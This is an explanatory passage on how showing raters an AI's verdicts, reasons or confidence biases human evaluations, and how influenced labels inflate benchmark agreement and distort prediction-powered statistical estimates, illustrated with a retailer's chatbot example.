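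*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance (2024)* questions that last conclusion. It reanalyses the re-arrest data by comparing participants with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. The score this decision-maker could achieve differed between the two orders, so similar raw scores did not mean that people had used the AI equally well. The reanalysis suggests that answering first can bring people's overall reliance closer to the right level without necessarily helping them tell when the AI's judgement is better than their own.

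How often the AI was right helps reconcile these findings. Answering first mainly protects people from wrong advice, but it can also keep them from benefiting from correct advice. In Yan's experiment half the recommendations were misleading, whereas the AI in the face-matching experiments was right 92.5% of the time, so there was little wrong advice to protect against. The veterinary figures show the same trade-off. Taken at face value, early predictions raised accuracy by 2 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4 when it was wrong, so they would raise accuracy overall if the AI were right more than two thirds of the time.

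When there are only two labels, such as "accurate" and "inaccurate", a second look also cannot make ratings more accurate than the blind first answers on items the machine got wrong. Seeing the machine's answer can only mislead a rater whose first answer was right. A rater whose first answer was wrong chose the same label as the machine, so seeing its answer confirms the mistake.

The face-matching results show how this plays out:

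| Share of all decisions | AI shown from the start | AI shown only after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected a right answer from the AI | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| Accepted a wrong answer from the AI after seeing it | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| Made the same mistake as the AI and never saw its answer | – | 1.9% |
| Total wrong | 7.7% | 6.8% |

Participants who answered first accepted fewer wrong AI answers after seeing them, but made the same mistakes as the AI more often overall (2.8% against 2.1%). An analysis of only the cases where the AI's answer was shown would miss this higher overall rate.

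Almost none of this evidence comes from people scoring the output of language models. Suffel's *Anchor-In-The-Loop* describes an experiment that will vary both the order and warnings about accuracy, but it concerns aviation-style forecasting and has no results yet.

### Keeping the ratings separate

Separate rating doesn't depend on whether raters will revise their answers. Berger and colleagues studied a simple version in which a person and an AI each answer without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides. This gives the same result as a majority vote of two people and one AI, but the second person is needed only when the first two answers differ.

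The researchers compared this method of separate answers with ordinary AI advice on more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people, in tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting false headlines. The method was more accurate than advice in all ten datasets, by 4.5 percentage points on average. It was about 10 points more accurate when the AI was right, which was 77% of the time, and about 12 points less accurate when the AI was wrong.

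The loss arises because many of the same items are hard for both people and machines. When the AI was right and the first person disagreed with it, the second person, who broke the tie, sided with the AI 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong and the first person disagreed, the second person rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time, and so overruled more than half of the people who had caught the mistake.

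The study's design favours separate answers in two ways. The method used a second person for 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, whereas people who received advice worked alone. Some of the gain may therefore come from the additional human answer, not from hiding the machine's answer. Berger and colleagues also simulated the tie-breakers by pairing answers from other experiments, in which nobody knew they were settling a dispute. Someone who receives only disputed cases might take more care, or start to guess which answer was the machine's.

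The earlier retailer example shows what these results could mean in practice. The machine is right on 800 of 1,000 answers. Blind raters are right on 80% of those 800 and 55% of the other 200. Raters who see the machine's label are right on 90% and 45%, respectively. Suppose also that two blind raters make independent mistakes within each group.

| | Correct labels | Machine errors corrected | Human work |
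|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 800 | 0 of 200 | None |
| One blind rater | 750 | 110 of 200 | 1,000 ratings |
| One rater who sees the machine's label | 810 | 90 of 200 | 1,000 ratings |
| Separate labels, second blind rater breaks ties | About 830 | About 60 of 200 | 1,270 ratings |
| Separate labels, faultless expert settles ties | 910 | 110 of 200 | 1,000 ratings and 270 expert decisions |

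An ordinary tie-breaker produces more correct labels than a rater who sees the machine's label, but corrects fewer of the machine's errors. The retailer should therefore not use these final labels to judge the machine, because they agree with it too often. If the retailer keeps the first blind ratings, it can still use them to identify 110 of the machine's 200 errors.

Most of the benefit in this example comes from the expert. A faultless expert is unrealistic, but someone who looks up the refund policy could come close on factual questions. Berger and colleagues also found that the choice of tie-breaker mattered. Separate answers beat AI advice by 6 to 17 points, depending on the first person's ability, when the tie-breaker came from the most accurate third of participants, but did 1 to 3 points worse when the tie-breaker came from the least accurate third. Even a faultless expert would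 not see the 90 answers that the first rater and the machine both got wrong.

### When the machine reads the human score

When people rate first, they don't see the machine's rating, but the machine's rating isn't independent if its prompt includes theirs. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested how an earlier score affects automated raters. Eight language models repeatedly scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt contained only the task, the text and the rubric. In another, it also described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and a "prior score". The researchers drew that score at random from 0 to 3.99, below the 4 needed for acceptance.

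The added information lowered the average score of seven of the eight models by more than the uncertainty in the estimates. Among those seven, the drop was 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.41 for GPT-4.1, but only 0.03 for Llama 3.3 70B. All these models are older than today's best, so the drops may be different for current models.

The earlier score may explain only part of the shift. The attempt number could have contributed, and telling the models that a text was a revision lowered some scores even without a number. The value of the earlier score also mattered more in some tests than in others. For one summary, each extra point in the earlier score raised GPT-4.1's rating by about 0.27 points. For one piece of creative writing, earlier scores of 1 and 3.9 had almost the same effect.

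Earlier labels reduced accuracy more clearly in a test on 441 business messages that people had checked for compliance with campaign rules. An older model had mislabelled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 22% of those when it judged them from scratch, and 11% when the prompt included the wrong label and information about an earlier attempt. On the other 219 messages, adding a deliberately wrong label lowered its accuracy from 76% to 68%.

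Instructions did not reliably correct the influence of the earlier evaluation. Telling GPT-4.1 to disregard that evaluation removed the average loss of accuracy on those 219 messages but did not reduce the shift in its scores for the summary. Asking it to reason step by step increased that shift.

The prompts did not say that a person had given the earlier score, so we can only infer that human scores have the same influence. But the risk is serious enough for the retailer to avoid. Suppose a rater gives the polite but wrong answer a 2, and the machine, which would have given it a 4 on its own, is shown the 2 and gives a 3. The gap has halved, and the machine appears to agree with people more than it does. If the retailer then shows the 3 to a second rater as the machine's rating, the first rater's judgement influences the second rater without either of them knowing.

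The retailer can fix this easily by having the software request a machine score based only on the chatbot's answer and the rubric, and store that score before sending the machine any human rating. If the retailer also wants a machine critique of its raters' scores, it can make a second request and keep that output separate.

### Choosing an order

Separate rating is best for checking a machine, because a disagreement then reflects two independent readings of the answer. The retailer doesn't need to do this for all 1,000 answers, since a random sample is enough to estimate how often the machine is wrong. The sample must include answers on which the rater and the machine agree, and someone must check some of those against the refund policy. Otherwise, mistakes that both make will count as correct.

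The evidence favours having the human and the machine rate separately, followed by a strong adjudicator, to get the best labels. An adjudicator no better than the first rater adds much less, and may make the labels worse where the machine is wrong. If the retailer can afford only one rater per answer, it is unclear whether that person should see the machine's label before or after rating. It is probably better to show the label first if the machine is usually right, and afterwards, with a chance to revise, if its mistakes are frequent or serious.

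None of the orders saves much money while a person still rates every answer. The veterinary radiologists who saw the AI's predictions from the start were no faster than those who answered first, although machine-first rating looks cheapest. Giving people fewer items to rate saves more. Duolingo cut one labelling job from about two weeks of annotators' time to about three hours by having a model apply guidelines its experts had refined. The retailer could do the same and spend part of the savings on blind ratings of a random sample.

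When one batch of human ratings has to both check the machine and supply good labels, letting raters revise their scores after seeing the machine's is a reasonable compromise. The retailer can use the locked first scores to test the machine and the final scores as labels. It can also have another group rate the same answers without ever seeing the machine's scores, to find out whether the first group is absorbing the machine's standards or taking less care over its first scores.

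## What raters are shown: verdicts, reasons, confidence or evidence

How a machine's output affects raters depends on what it contains as well as when they see it. For the polite chatbot answer with the wrong refund period, the retailer could show raters the machine's verdict ("accurate"), its reasons, its confidence, or the passage of the refund policy that it found. A rater can copy the verdict without reading the answer, but the passage contains no verdict, so the rater has to compare it with the answer. Reasons may include the same passage, but they also give a conclusion that the rater can accept without checking.

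### Routing doubtful items to people

Jain and colleagues tested such displays at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini gave to users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers judged each sentence, and their majority verdict became the reference label. The automated rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, that the researchers had trained to split a sentence into claims, search the web, select word-for-word quotations, reason about each claim and give a verdict.

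Overall, the machine was more accurate than individual raters (87.7% against 75.1%), who came from Prolific and could also search the web. On the sentences about which the machine was least sure, however, people did better. The researchers therefore divided the work by a simple rule:

1. Run the model 50 times on the sentence and discard any output in the wrong format.
2. Take the most common verdict as the machine's label. Its confidence is the share of the remaining outputs that gave this verdict, which lies between 0.5 and 1.
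3. If the confidence is above 0.62, keep the machine's label.
4. Otherwise, ask several people and use their majority label, counting a tie as "inaccurate".

This sent 280 sentences to people, about 15% of the total. Their majority votes were right on 71.3% of these sentences and the machine on 60.5%, which raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. The gain is

share sent to people × (people's accuracy − machine's accuracy) = 0.146 × (71.3 − 60.5) ≈ 1.6 points.

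That amounts to about 30 more correct labels. But routing still missed confident mistakes, which are its main weakness. About 125 of the machine's 236 mistakes had confidence scores above 0.62, so nobody reviewed them.

The gain may also be smaller on new material, because the researchers chose 0.62 after seeing which thresholds worked best on the same sentences. A range of thresholds below 0.74 beat the machine alone, so the result doesn't depend on that exact value.

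A follow-up, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), set its thresholds on separate data and found almost no gain. The study gave GPT-5-mini and more than 420 people questions on facts, long texts, academic subjects and deception. Routing raised accuracy on 952 test questions from 68.9% to 69.3%, or about four more correct answers. The study was far too small to distinguish such a gain from chance.

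Two conditions that had helped at DeepMind were weaker here. The model was wrong and the majority of people were right on only 8.9% of questions, so perfect routing could have added at most 8.9 points. The model's confidence also did little to identify those questions. On the questions about deception, it was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Before using routing, the retailer should check on its own data that low confidence identifies the model's mistakes and that raters do better than the model on those items.

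### Comparing the displays

Jain and colleagues then ran ten parallel experiments, each with its own group of about 72 raters, to find out what to show the people who rate the doubtful sentences. One group worked unaided, and the others saw different parts of the machine's output. The table shows individual accuracy on the 280 sentences for most of the groups. "Higher" and "lower" mean a statistically clear difference from the unaided group.

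| Raters saw | Machine's verdict right | Machine's verdict wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the machine | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change | 68.7% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Verdict | Higher | No clear change | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Higher | Lower | No clear change |
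| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | About 45% | 69.8% |
| Quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 84% | Lower | No clear change |
| Two opposed arguments | No clear change | No clear change | 64.9% |

(The 45% is a calculation from the other figures in its row. The paper also gives 69.3% for unaided raters on all 280 sentences, but only 67.3% fits its separate figures for right and wrong verdicts.)

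Verdicts with reasoning helped most when the machine was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. The two effects largely cancelled out, so overall accuracy hardly changed. On-screen warnings that the output could be misleading did not prevent the harm. Confidence scores did not prevent it either, even though every score on these sentences was only about 50–62% and the researchers had told raters to read it as the chance that the machine was right. On average, raters would have been more accurate if they had relied on their own judgement.

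The line between harmful and harmless displays is less sharp than the table suggests. When the machine was wrong, a verdict with a confidence score clearly lowered accuracy, by 0.36 on the statistical model's scale. The largest drop among the displays with no clear effect was 0.34, so the results don't establish that a bare verdict is safe.

Quotations with search results were the only display that clearly raised overall accuracy. They added 8 points when the machine was right and showed no sign of harm when it was wrong. This result is promising but not conclusive, because the p-value was 0.023 and the researchers compared nine displays with unaided rating. If none of the nine had any effect, chance would produce at least one result this strong about one time in five. The advantage over displays that included reasoning was also too small to rule out chance.

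Search results without selected quotations made no clear difference, so the benefit may have come from having the relevant passages picked out. Raters took longer per sentence with any kind of assistance than with none, and longest with search results alone.

Offering some raters double their hourly pay for reaching 80% accuracy didn't solve the problem either. The bonus raised unaided raters' accuracy from about 61% to 67% on the sentences that the machine got wrong. But among raters offered the bonus, those who saw verdicts and reasoning still did clearly worse on these sentences than those who worked unaided.

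### Opposed arguments and alternative answers

The two opposed arguments were full outputs, one arguing for "accurate" and the other for "inaccurate". They neither helped nor harmed, perhaps because raters ignored them. The text was twice as long as the next longest display, and the researchers had not trained the model to argue both sides. A shorter or better-argued exchange might have a different effect.

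Xu and colleagues tried a shorter display, showing people the model's two most likely answers with a brief explanation of each. On 122 questions with low model confidence, individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 points where the model was right and 5.3 where it was wrong, and the smaller gain could be chance. The display did little to help people find the model's mistakes. Xu and colleagues describe this as over-reliance, although people did no worse on those questions than they had alone.

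People also tended to settle on the first suggestion and give less weight to the second, even when the second was right. A retailer that shows two possible labels should therefore put them in random order.

In a third condition, GPT-5-mini broke each question into smaller ones and passed those it was unsure about to people. This failed on all 17 test items about deception. The smaller questions covered the subject of the conversation, such as gardening advice, but not whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. A display can therefore mislead raters by directing them to the wrong question, even if every answer it shows is correct.

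### When reasons replace reading

Showing raters written reasons can make them less likely to read the evidence. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 people assess an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims, half of them wrong. Everyone saw the verdict and a certainty score, and could click to open two source documents. Of the people shown no written reasons, 83% opened every document, compared with 55–57% of those shown reasons for the verdict or for the AI's uncertainty.

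Less reading didn't lead to clearly worse decisions. People chose to use the AI's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong, with no clear difference between the groups. Perhaps reading one document was often enough. Because every group could open the documents, the experiment can't show how much the documents helped people avoid relying on wrong verdicts.

In an early trial of the same task, Warren and colleagues asked people whether a claim was true. Participants often read the documents and ignored the AI. The researchers then added a time limit and asked instead whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research. The retailer could make the opposite change and ask raters "Is the refund period correct?" instead of "Do you accept this label?"

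Evidence can also persuade people for poor reasons. Warren and colleagues had removed the names of the sources, and some participants took statistics as a sign that a document was reliable. A rater might likewise trust an outdated refund policy because it contains exact dates and amounts.

Seeing reasons does not necessarily help raters find mistakes. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) asked 19 students to judge whether a model's answers to mathematics problems were right. The students were correct 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's reasoning. The difference, about four judgements out of 152, is not evidence that the reasoning harmed accuracy, but there is no sign that it helped.

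Zhu and colleagues also used language models in place of human readers to compare explanations from weaker and stronger models. The stronger models gave more right answers, but their explanations did not make it easier to tell right answers from wrong ones, and were often worse at this when the answer was wrong. One possible cause is training on human preferences, which can make all explanations more fluent, including those for wrong answers. The judgements of the models used as readers matched the students' only moderately, so the result needs testing with people. If it holds, a retailer that upgrades its automated rater will have fewer mistakes to catch, but the remaining ones may come with more convincing reasons.

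### When the raters improved

The DeepMind researchers then collected enough ratings from people shown quotations to take majority votes. There were 264 raters, and people from the earlier experiments could take part. Their majority votes were right on 84.5% of the 280 doubtful sentences, which brought the whole pipeline's accuracy to 91.3%. In a later wave, the researchers retested unaided rating and three displays, with an average of 471 people per experiment.

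| Who labelled the 280 doubtful sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| The machine | 87.7% |
| First-wave raters, unaided | 89.3% |
| Raters from the open pool, with quotations | 91.3% |
| Later-wave raters, unaided | 90.3% |
| Later-wave raters, with quotations | 90.5% |
| Later-wave raters, with quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 88.9% |

(All the human labels are majority votes.)

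Practice, rather than the quotations, could account for half or more of the rise from 89.3% to 91.3%. Many of the 264 raters may have had more practice than those in the first wave, and later-wave raters reached 90.3% without any help, even though the researchers collected fewer votes per sentence (3.6 instead of 5.5).

By the later wave, individual unaided accuracy on all the sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the doubtful sentences it was 74.1%, and quotations no longer made a clear difference. Raters could search the web in every experiment, so experienced ones may have learned to find good sources themselves. The fullest display now lowered accuracy on the doubtful sentences to 70.0%, as one would expect if better raters still moved towards the judgements of a machine that was right on only 60.5% of those sentences.

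It is less clear why the raters improved. Practice may have helped, since they had done this task before and some had done similar tasks for other teams. But the researchers compared successive groups from the same pool rather than tracking individuals, so the results may have improved partly because weaker raters dropped out. People could also join several of the later experiments, so some "unaided" raters had probably seen the machine's output in another session and learned from it.

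The size of the improvement is also uncertain for majority votes. Their accuracy on all the sentences was 85.8% in the later wave, but the paper gives both 80.6% and 84.7% for the first wave, so the gain was either about 5 points or about 1.

A display that helps the retailer's new raters may be useless or harmful a few months later, so the retailer should repeat the comparison with blind ratings as its raters gain experience.

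### A wrong verdict can come with good evidence

To measure over-reliance, Jain and colleagues counted the machine as wrong whenever its final verdict was wrong. This works well for a display that includes the verdict but, as they acknowledge, less well for quotations, because a wrong verdict can rest on sound evidence.

Suppose the retailer's machine labels an answer "accurate" and quotes the correct 30-day refund period, but fails to detect that the chatbot told the customer 60 days. A rater who sees only the quotation may spot the mistake at once. If the machine instead quotes last year's policy, a rater who reads it carefully still reaches the wrong label. Both cases count as "machine wrong", although the quotation helped the rater in the first case and misled the rater in the second.

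The 64.0% accuracy with quotations may therefore average cases where the quotations exposed the machine's mistake with cases where they caused a mistake. This figure doesn't show that raters can resist misleading evidence. The quotations can also be one-sided, because the researchers always displayed an output that had reached the machine's majority verdict. To test resistance directly, an experimenter would have to plant errors in the evidence, such as an outdated policy or a quotation that leaves out an exception.

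### Withholding advice on some items

The retailer could also show the machine's verdict on only some answers. The DeepMind results suggest hiding it on doubtful answers, where raters may do better without it. But raters who notice that some verdicts are missing may start to treat the remaining ones differently.

Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested this with 455 people who made eight financial decisions and could reconsider each one after the AI's advice. One group received advice every time. The other group saw "No advice available" instead on two decisions, picked at random from the third to the sixth. On the last two decisions, the AI advised everyone to switch to a different option.

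| Participants | Accepted the final advice after receiving advice every time | Accepted the final advice after two gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Rated their own financial skill highly (top 30%) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The gaps clearly affected self-rated experts differently from other participants, but the fall among the others could be due to chance. Among the experts, the gaps seem to have prevented a decline in accepting advice. When their first answer was poor, experts who always received advice accepted it 57% of the time early on and 41% later, while those in the group with gaps accepted it 61% of the time early on and 67% later.

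Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that constant advice tires people who trust their own judgement. Experts who had gaps in the advice did report less mental effort, but the researchers attributed only about 2 percentage points of extra acceptance to this. The groups also received different instructions. Those with gaps read that the AI would advise when its input was likely to be useful, although the gaps were random.

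The advice in this experiment was always sound, so accepting more of it could not make a decision worse. If the machine were fallible, raters who accepted more of its advice would also accept some wrong verdicts. The result also matters for a blind hold-out, because hiding some ratings may change how raters use the ones they do see. If the retailer hides only doubtful verdicts, raters may assume that every visible one is reliable. Wolczynski and colleagues found no clear rise in experts' confidence in the AI's advice, but they withheld advice at random, which gave the experts no real reason to be more confident in it.

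### Showing several AI opinions

Another option is to show raters verdicts from several models, so they can see when the models disagree. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, gave 260 people advice from one, three or five AI advisers. Participants predicted people's incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, or whether someone would want a second date. Each answered 50 questions and could revise every answer after seeing the advice. Each adviser was right 70% of the time.

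People made better decisions with three advisers than with one on two of the three tasks. Average accuracy on the income task was 73.7% with three advisers and 70.6% with one, and median accuracy on the dating task was 68% with three and 64% with one. Five advisers were not clearly better than one on any task. When the five split three to two, their advice did not clearly improve on people's first answers.

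Agreement among the advisers strongly affected how people used their advice. With three advisers, the results for cases where the participant first disagreed with the majority were:

| Task | Kept a right answer against a wrong majority: all three agreed | Kept a right answer: one dissented | Switched to a right majority: all three agreed | Switched to a right majority: one dissented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
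| Income | 21% | 60% | 90% | 46% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% | 54% | 31% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% | 59% | 37% |

One dissenting adviser made people more likely to keep a right answer and less likely to correct a wrong one. This was partly reasonable, because the advisers were more often right when they all agreed. In a second study with 88 new participants, Tsuchiya and Baba gave the three advisers names, faces and a conversational tone, which had no clear effect on accuracy or reliance.

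People also follow AI advice more when its component judgements agree, even if agreement doesn't make the advice more likely to be right. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to assess used-car prices with an AI that combined a judgement from photographs with one from the car's specifications. The researchers chose cars for which the combined advice was right 75% of the time, whether or not the two judgements agreed. Participants followed the advice more when shown that the judgements agreed, but being shown a disagreement didn't change how much they followed it.

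Written explanations improved decisions in this experiment, but Mishra and colleagues found that explanations, too, made people follow the AI's advice more, whether it was right or wrong. Following the advice more can raise accuracy when the AI is usually right.

The retailer should therefore be careful about displaying "three out of three models agree". Models with similar training can make the same mistake about the refund period, and their agreement may discourage the rater from looking it up. Before showing such a message, the retailer can use blind ratings to find out how often unanimous verdicts are wrong. It can also use disagreement between models to choose answers for human review without showing raters the verdicts.

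## How influenced ratings distort benchmarks and estimates

If a rater changes a score from 2 to 3 after seeing the machine's 4, and the retailer uses that 3 as a reference label, the machine seems more accurate than it is. The 3 also distorts the results of any statistical method that uses human ratings to correct machine ratings.

### Scoring a model against labels it influenced

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara measured this inflation in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*. They asked crowdworkers to label quotes from recorded community conversations by theme, using two datasets of 200 quotes each. The New York quotes were about the pandemic and had 20 possible themes, such as family and friends as an influence on health decisions. The Boston quotes were about local problems and had 41. Five people labelled each quote, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it. The preprint reports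 410 annotators and the conference version reports 350.

Some annotators worked without suggestions. For the New York quotes, others saw themes suggested by GPT-4 in one of three displays: a list below the quote, the same list with a note that it came from AI, or options already highlighted in the form. The researchers also tested the plain list on the Boston quotes and with suggestions from Llama 3.1 70B. Far stronger models have since replaced both models.

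A majority of the five annotators chose 40% of the themes that GPT-4 had picked for the New York quotes when they saw no suggestions, and 81–87% when they did, depending on how the suggestions were displayed. The share chosen by all five was 8% without suggestions and 38% when the form highlighted GPT-4's themes in advance.

Majority voting probably magnified the effect, because it removes mistakes that annotators make independently but strengthens an influence they share. If each of five annotators has a 45% chance of choosing a theme, a majority will choose it about 41% of the time. If a suggestion raises each annotator's chance to 70%, a majority will choose it about 84% of the time.

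The researchers then scored GPT-4 against both sets of human labels, using a measure called F1. It combines precision, the share of the model's labels that the reference labels confirm, with recall, the share of the reference labels that the model found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For example, one theme covered people who based health decisions on data. By majority vote, unassisted raters found it in 4 quotes, and raters who saw GPT-4's list found it in 19.

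| | Unassisted labels | Labels made with GPT-4's list |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes with the theme, according to people | 4 | 19 |
| Quotes with the theme, according to GPT-4 | 18 | 18 |
| Quotes on which both agree | 4 | 15 |
| Precision | 22% | 83% |
| Recall | 100% | 79% |
| F1 | 0.36 | 0.81 |

(The paper gives the first and last rows. The rest is a reconstruction, using the only whole numbers that fit them.)

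GPT-4's labels are the same in both columns, so its score rose only because the reference labels changed. GPT-4's average F1 across the 20 themes rose from 0.47 to 0.79, and Llama's rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when people had seen Llama's suggestions. An analyst would also reach a different conclusion about the community, because basing decisions on data went from the rarest of three personal motives to joint second.

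Annotators who saw GPT-4's suggestions averaged 66–79 seconds per quote, compared with 54 for those without, although an extra question about the suggestions may explain some of the difference. They felt more confident and believed they understood the task better, but failed simple comprehension checks about as often as the others. The researchers therefore would not have been able to tell from the checks or the annotators' confidence that the labels had shifted.

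The experiment does not show which labels were better. The themes were open to interpretation, and in a preliminary test unassisted annotators agreed with one another only weakly or moderately. The rise from 0.47 to 0.79 is strong evidence that the suggestions affected GPT-4's measured score, but 0.47 isn't necessarily its true score either.

### Why agreement is misleading

According to *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, researchers typically collect expert ratings for a convenient sample and let a model replace the experts if its agreement with them passes a chosen threshold. This test is invalid if the experts saw the model's ratings.

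Suppose the retailer's raters copy the machine on a share d of answers. On the rest they judge for themselves and agree with it at a rate a. The retailer then observes an agreement of

d + (1 − d)a.

If raters agree with the machine on 70% of answers when rating blind, and they copy its rating on 40% of answers, observed agreement is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 82%. A machine that needs 80% to pass would fail with blind ratings but pass once raters copied it on a third of the answers. If the retailer knows the blind agreement rate, a, it can rearrange the formula to estimate the share of answers copied, d = (observed − a) / (1 − a). This assumes that raters are equally likely to copy on easy and hard answers.

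Copying also makes raters agree more often, as happened when translators saw the machine's error marks. Suppose two raters agree 70% of the time when they can't see the machine's ratings, and when they can, each independently copies the machine on 40% of answers. Both copy on 16% of answers, where they always agree. On the other 84%, at least one of them judges the answer without copying, and they agree 70% of the time. Overall, they now agree about 75% of the time, although neither has become a more reliable judge.

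In *ChatGPT, why can't anyone afford a house?* (Francis, Leuzinger and colleagues, 2026), annotators labelled comments about the housing market for the worry expressed, the causes blamed and the remedies favoured. They labelled one set of comments on their own, and later corrected a language model's labels on another. In the second round they agreed with each other much more, and how often labels appeared and which ones appeared together both changed significantly.

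The model's own labels did not shift in the same way, which makes it less likely that the second set of comments had different content. Practice may still explain part of the higher agreement, because everyone worked with the model's labels last. Francis and colleagues describe the result as an erosion of human subjectivity. That is a loss if the labels are meant to record how differently people read a comment. But for a question with one right answer, such as the length of a refund period, disagreement among raters is mostly error.

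Agreement can also influence which procedure a team chooses. For *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators checked a model's sentiment and emotion labels on 40 texts. Their agreement with the model and with each other was between 70% and 80%. When they labelled without seeing the model's answers, agreement fell only slightly, but the work took about 50% longer. The team therefore used the procedure of checking the model's labels for another 160 texts. The small fall suggests the model had little influence, but two people and 40 texts are too few to rule out a moderate influence.

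### Counting the machine twice

Some evaluations average the human and machine scores. If the human has already moved towards the machine by a weight w, the average is

½ × [(1 − w) × human + w × machine] + ½ × machine,

which gives the machine a total weight of (1 + w)/2. With w = 0.5, the supposedly equal average is three quarters machine and one quarter human. For the answer with the wrong refund period, a blind 2 and the machine's 4 average 3. If the rater has already moved to a 3, the average is 3.5.

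Hiring more raters reduces this problem without removing it. An average of three raters and one machine should give people three quarters of the weight. If all three raters move their scores halfway to the machine's, their own judgement gets only three eighths of the weight and the machine's score gets five eighths.

Influence can also keep disagreements from reaching an expert who should settle them. Suppose the retailer sends an answer to an expert when the human and machine scores differ by at least two points. With a machine score of 4, the rater's blind score of 2 would trigger a review, but the influenced score of 3 would not. The retailer would then publish a 3.5 for an answer that deserved a 2, and the small gap between the scores would make the 3.5 look reliable.

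### Correcting many machine ratings with a few human ones

Statisticians have developed a better way to combine the two kinds of rating. People rate a random sample, the sample shows how far the machine's scores are off on average, and the retailer subtracts that error from the machine's mean over all its answers. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, gave this approach its name and extended it from averages to many other statistics. For an average, the estimate is

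machine's mean on all answers − mean of (machine − human) on the sampled answers.

Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the machine's mean over a very large number of answers is 0.80. Raters score 400 random answers without seeing the machine's scores, which are on average 0.10 higher than theirs. The corrected estimate of the mean is therefore 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70.

The method also gives a confidence interval:

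estimate ± 1.96 × √(s²/n + v/N),

where s is the standard deviation of the differences between machine and human, n is the number of human ratings, v is the variance of the machine's scores and N is the number of answers that only the machine scored. With a very large N, the second term hardly matters. If s is 0.40, the margin is 1.96 × 0.40/√400 ≈ 0.04, and the interval runs from about 0.66 to 0.74. The closer the machine's scores track the human ones, the smaller s becomes and the fewer human ratings the retailer needs.

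The method has spread quickly in language model evaluation because it works with any automated rater, however biased. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that the corrected estimate is right on average for yes-or-no labels, whatever the number of human ratings. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adapts the method to search rankings. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents a tool that applies it to standard statistical tests and requires at least 15 human labels.

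A second approach, two-stage sampling, treats the missing human ratings as ordinary missing data. In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, the machine rates every item and people then rate a subsample. The analyst predicts the missing human ratings from the machine's and corrects those predictions using the observed human ratings, each weighted according to its chance of selection. Statisticians call this estimator doubly robust because it remains valid if either the prediction model or the selection probabilities are right. The researcher sets the selection probabilities and so knows them, which makes the estimate valid even if the machine predicts human ratings badly.

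All these methods allow for inaccurate machine ratings, but they treat human ratings as the standard. Angelopoulos and colleagues call the human ratings "trusted but scarce", and the two-stage method explicitly assumes they are the gold standard. That assumption fails when raters have seen the machine's scores.

### How the correction fails

Suppose each rater moves a share w of the way from a blind score to the machine's. The difference that remains is

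machine − influenced human = machine − [(1 − w) × blind human + w × machine] = (1 − w) × (machine − blind human).

Every difference therefore shrinks by the factor (1 − w), and so do their mean and standard deviation. The retailer subtracts too little, and its estimate becomes

true mean + w × (machine's mean − true mean).

For the retailer's 400 sampled answers, with a true mean of 0.70, the results are:

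| | Blind ratings | Raters move halfway (w = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference between machine and human | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Standard deviation of the differences | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Corrected estimate | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| 95% interval | 0.66–0.74 | 0.73–0.77 |

(The intervals ignore the small error in the machine's mean.)

With influenced ratings, the interval is half as wide and excludes the true value. Smaller differences between human and machine ratings narrow the interval, as they would if the machine predicted human judgement well, but here the differences are smaller only because the raters moved their ratings towards the machine's.

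Collecting more ratings of the same kind makes this worse. Suppose raters move only a fifth of the way, so that the estimate is 0.72 on average. With 400 ratings, a supposed 95% interval contains the true value about 76% of the time. With 1,600 ratings, the interval is half as wide but still centred on 0.72, so it contains the true value only about 29% of the time.

The interval narrows less for yes-or-no labels, because a rater cannot move halfway towards the machine's label. If raters copy half of the machine labels they would otherwise have rejected, the estimate is again 0.75 but the interval is about 0.72–0.78, which still excludes 0.70.

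No adjustment to the formula can recover the missing information. If the retailer ignored the machine's scores and averaged the 400 influenced ratings, it would again get 0.75. A refinement called PPI++ uses the data to decide how much weight to give the machine's scores, and gives them less when they track the human ratings poorly. Influenced ratings track the machine's scores closely, so PPI++ gives those scores more weight. Methods that first estimate the machine's error rates have the same weakness. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes a correction that relies on a human calibration set. If the raters who labelled that set accepted some of the machine's mistakes, the machine's error rates will look too low.

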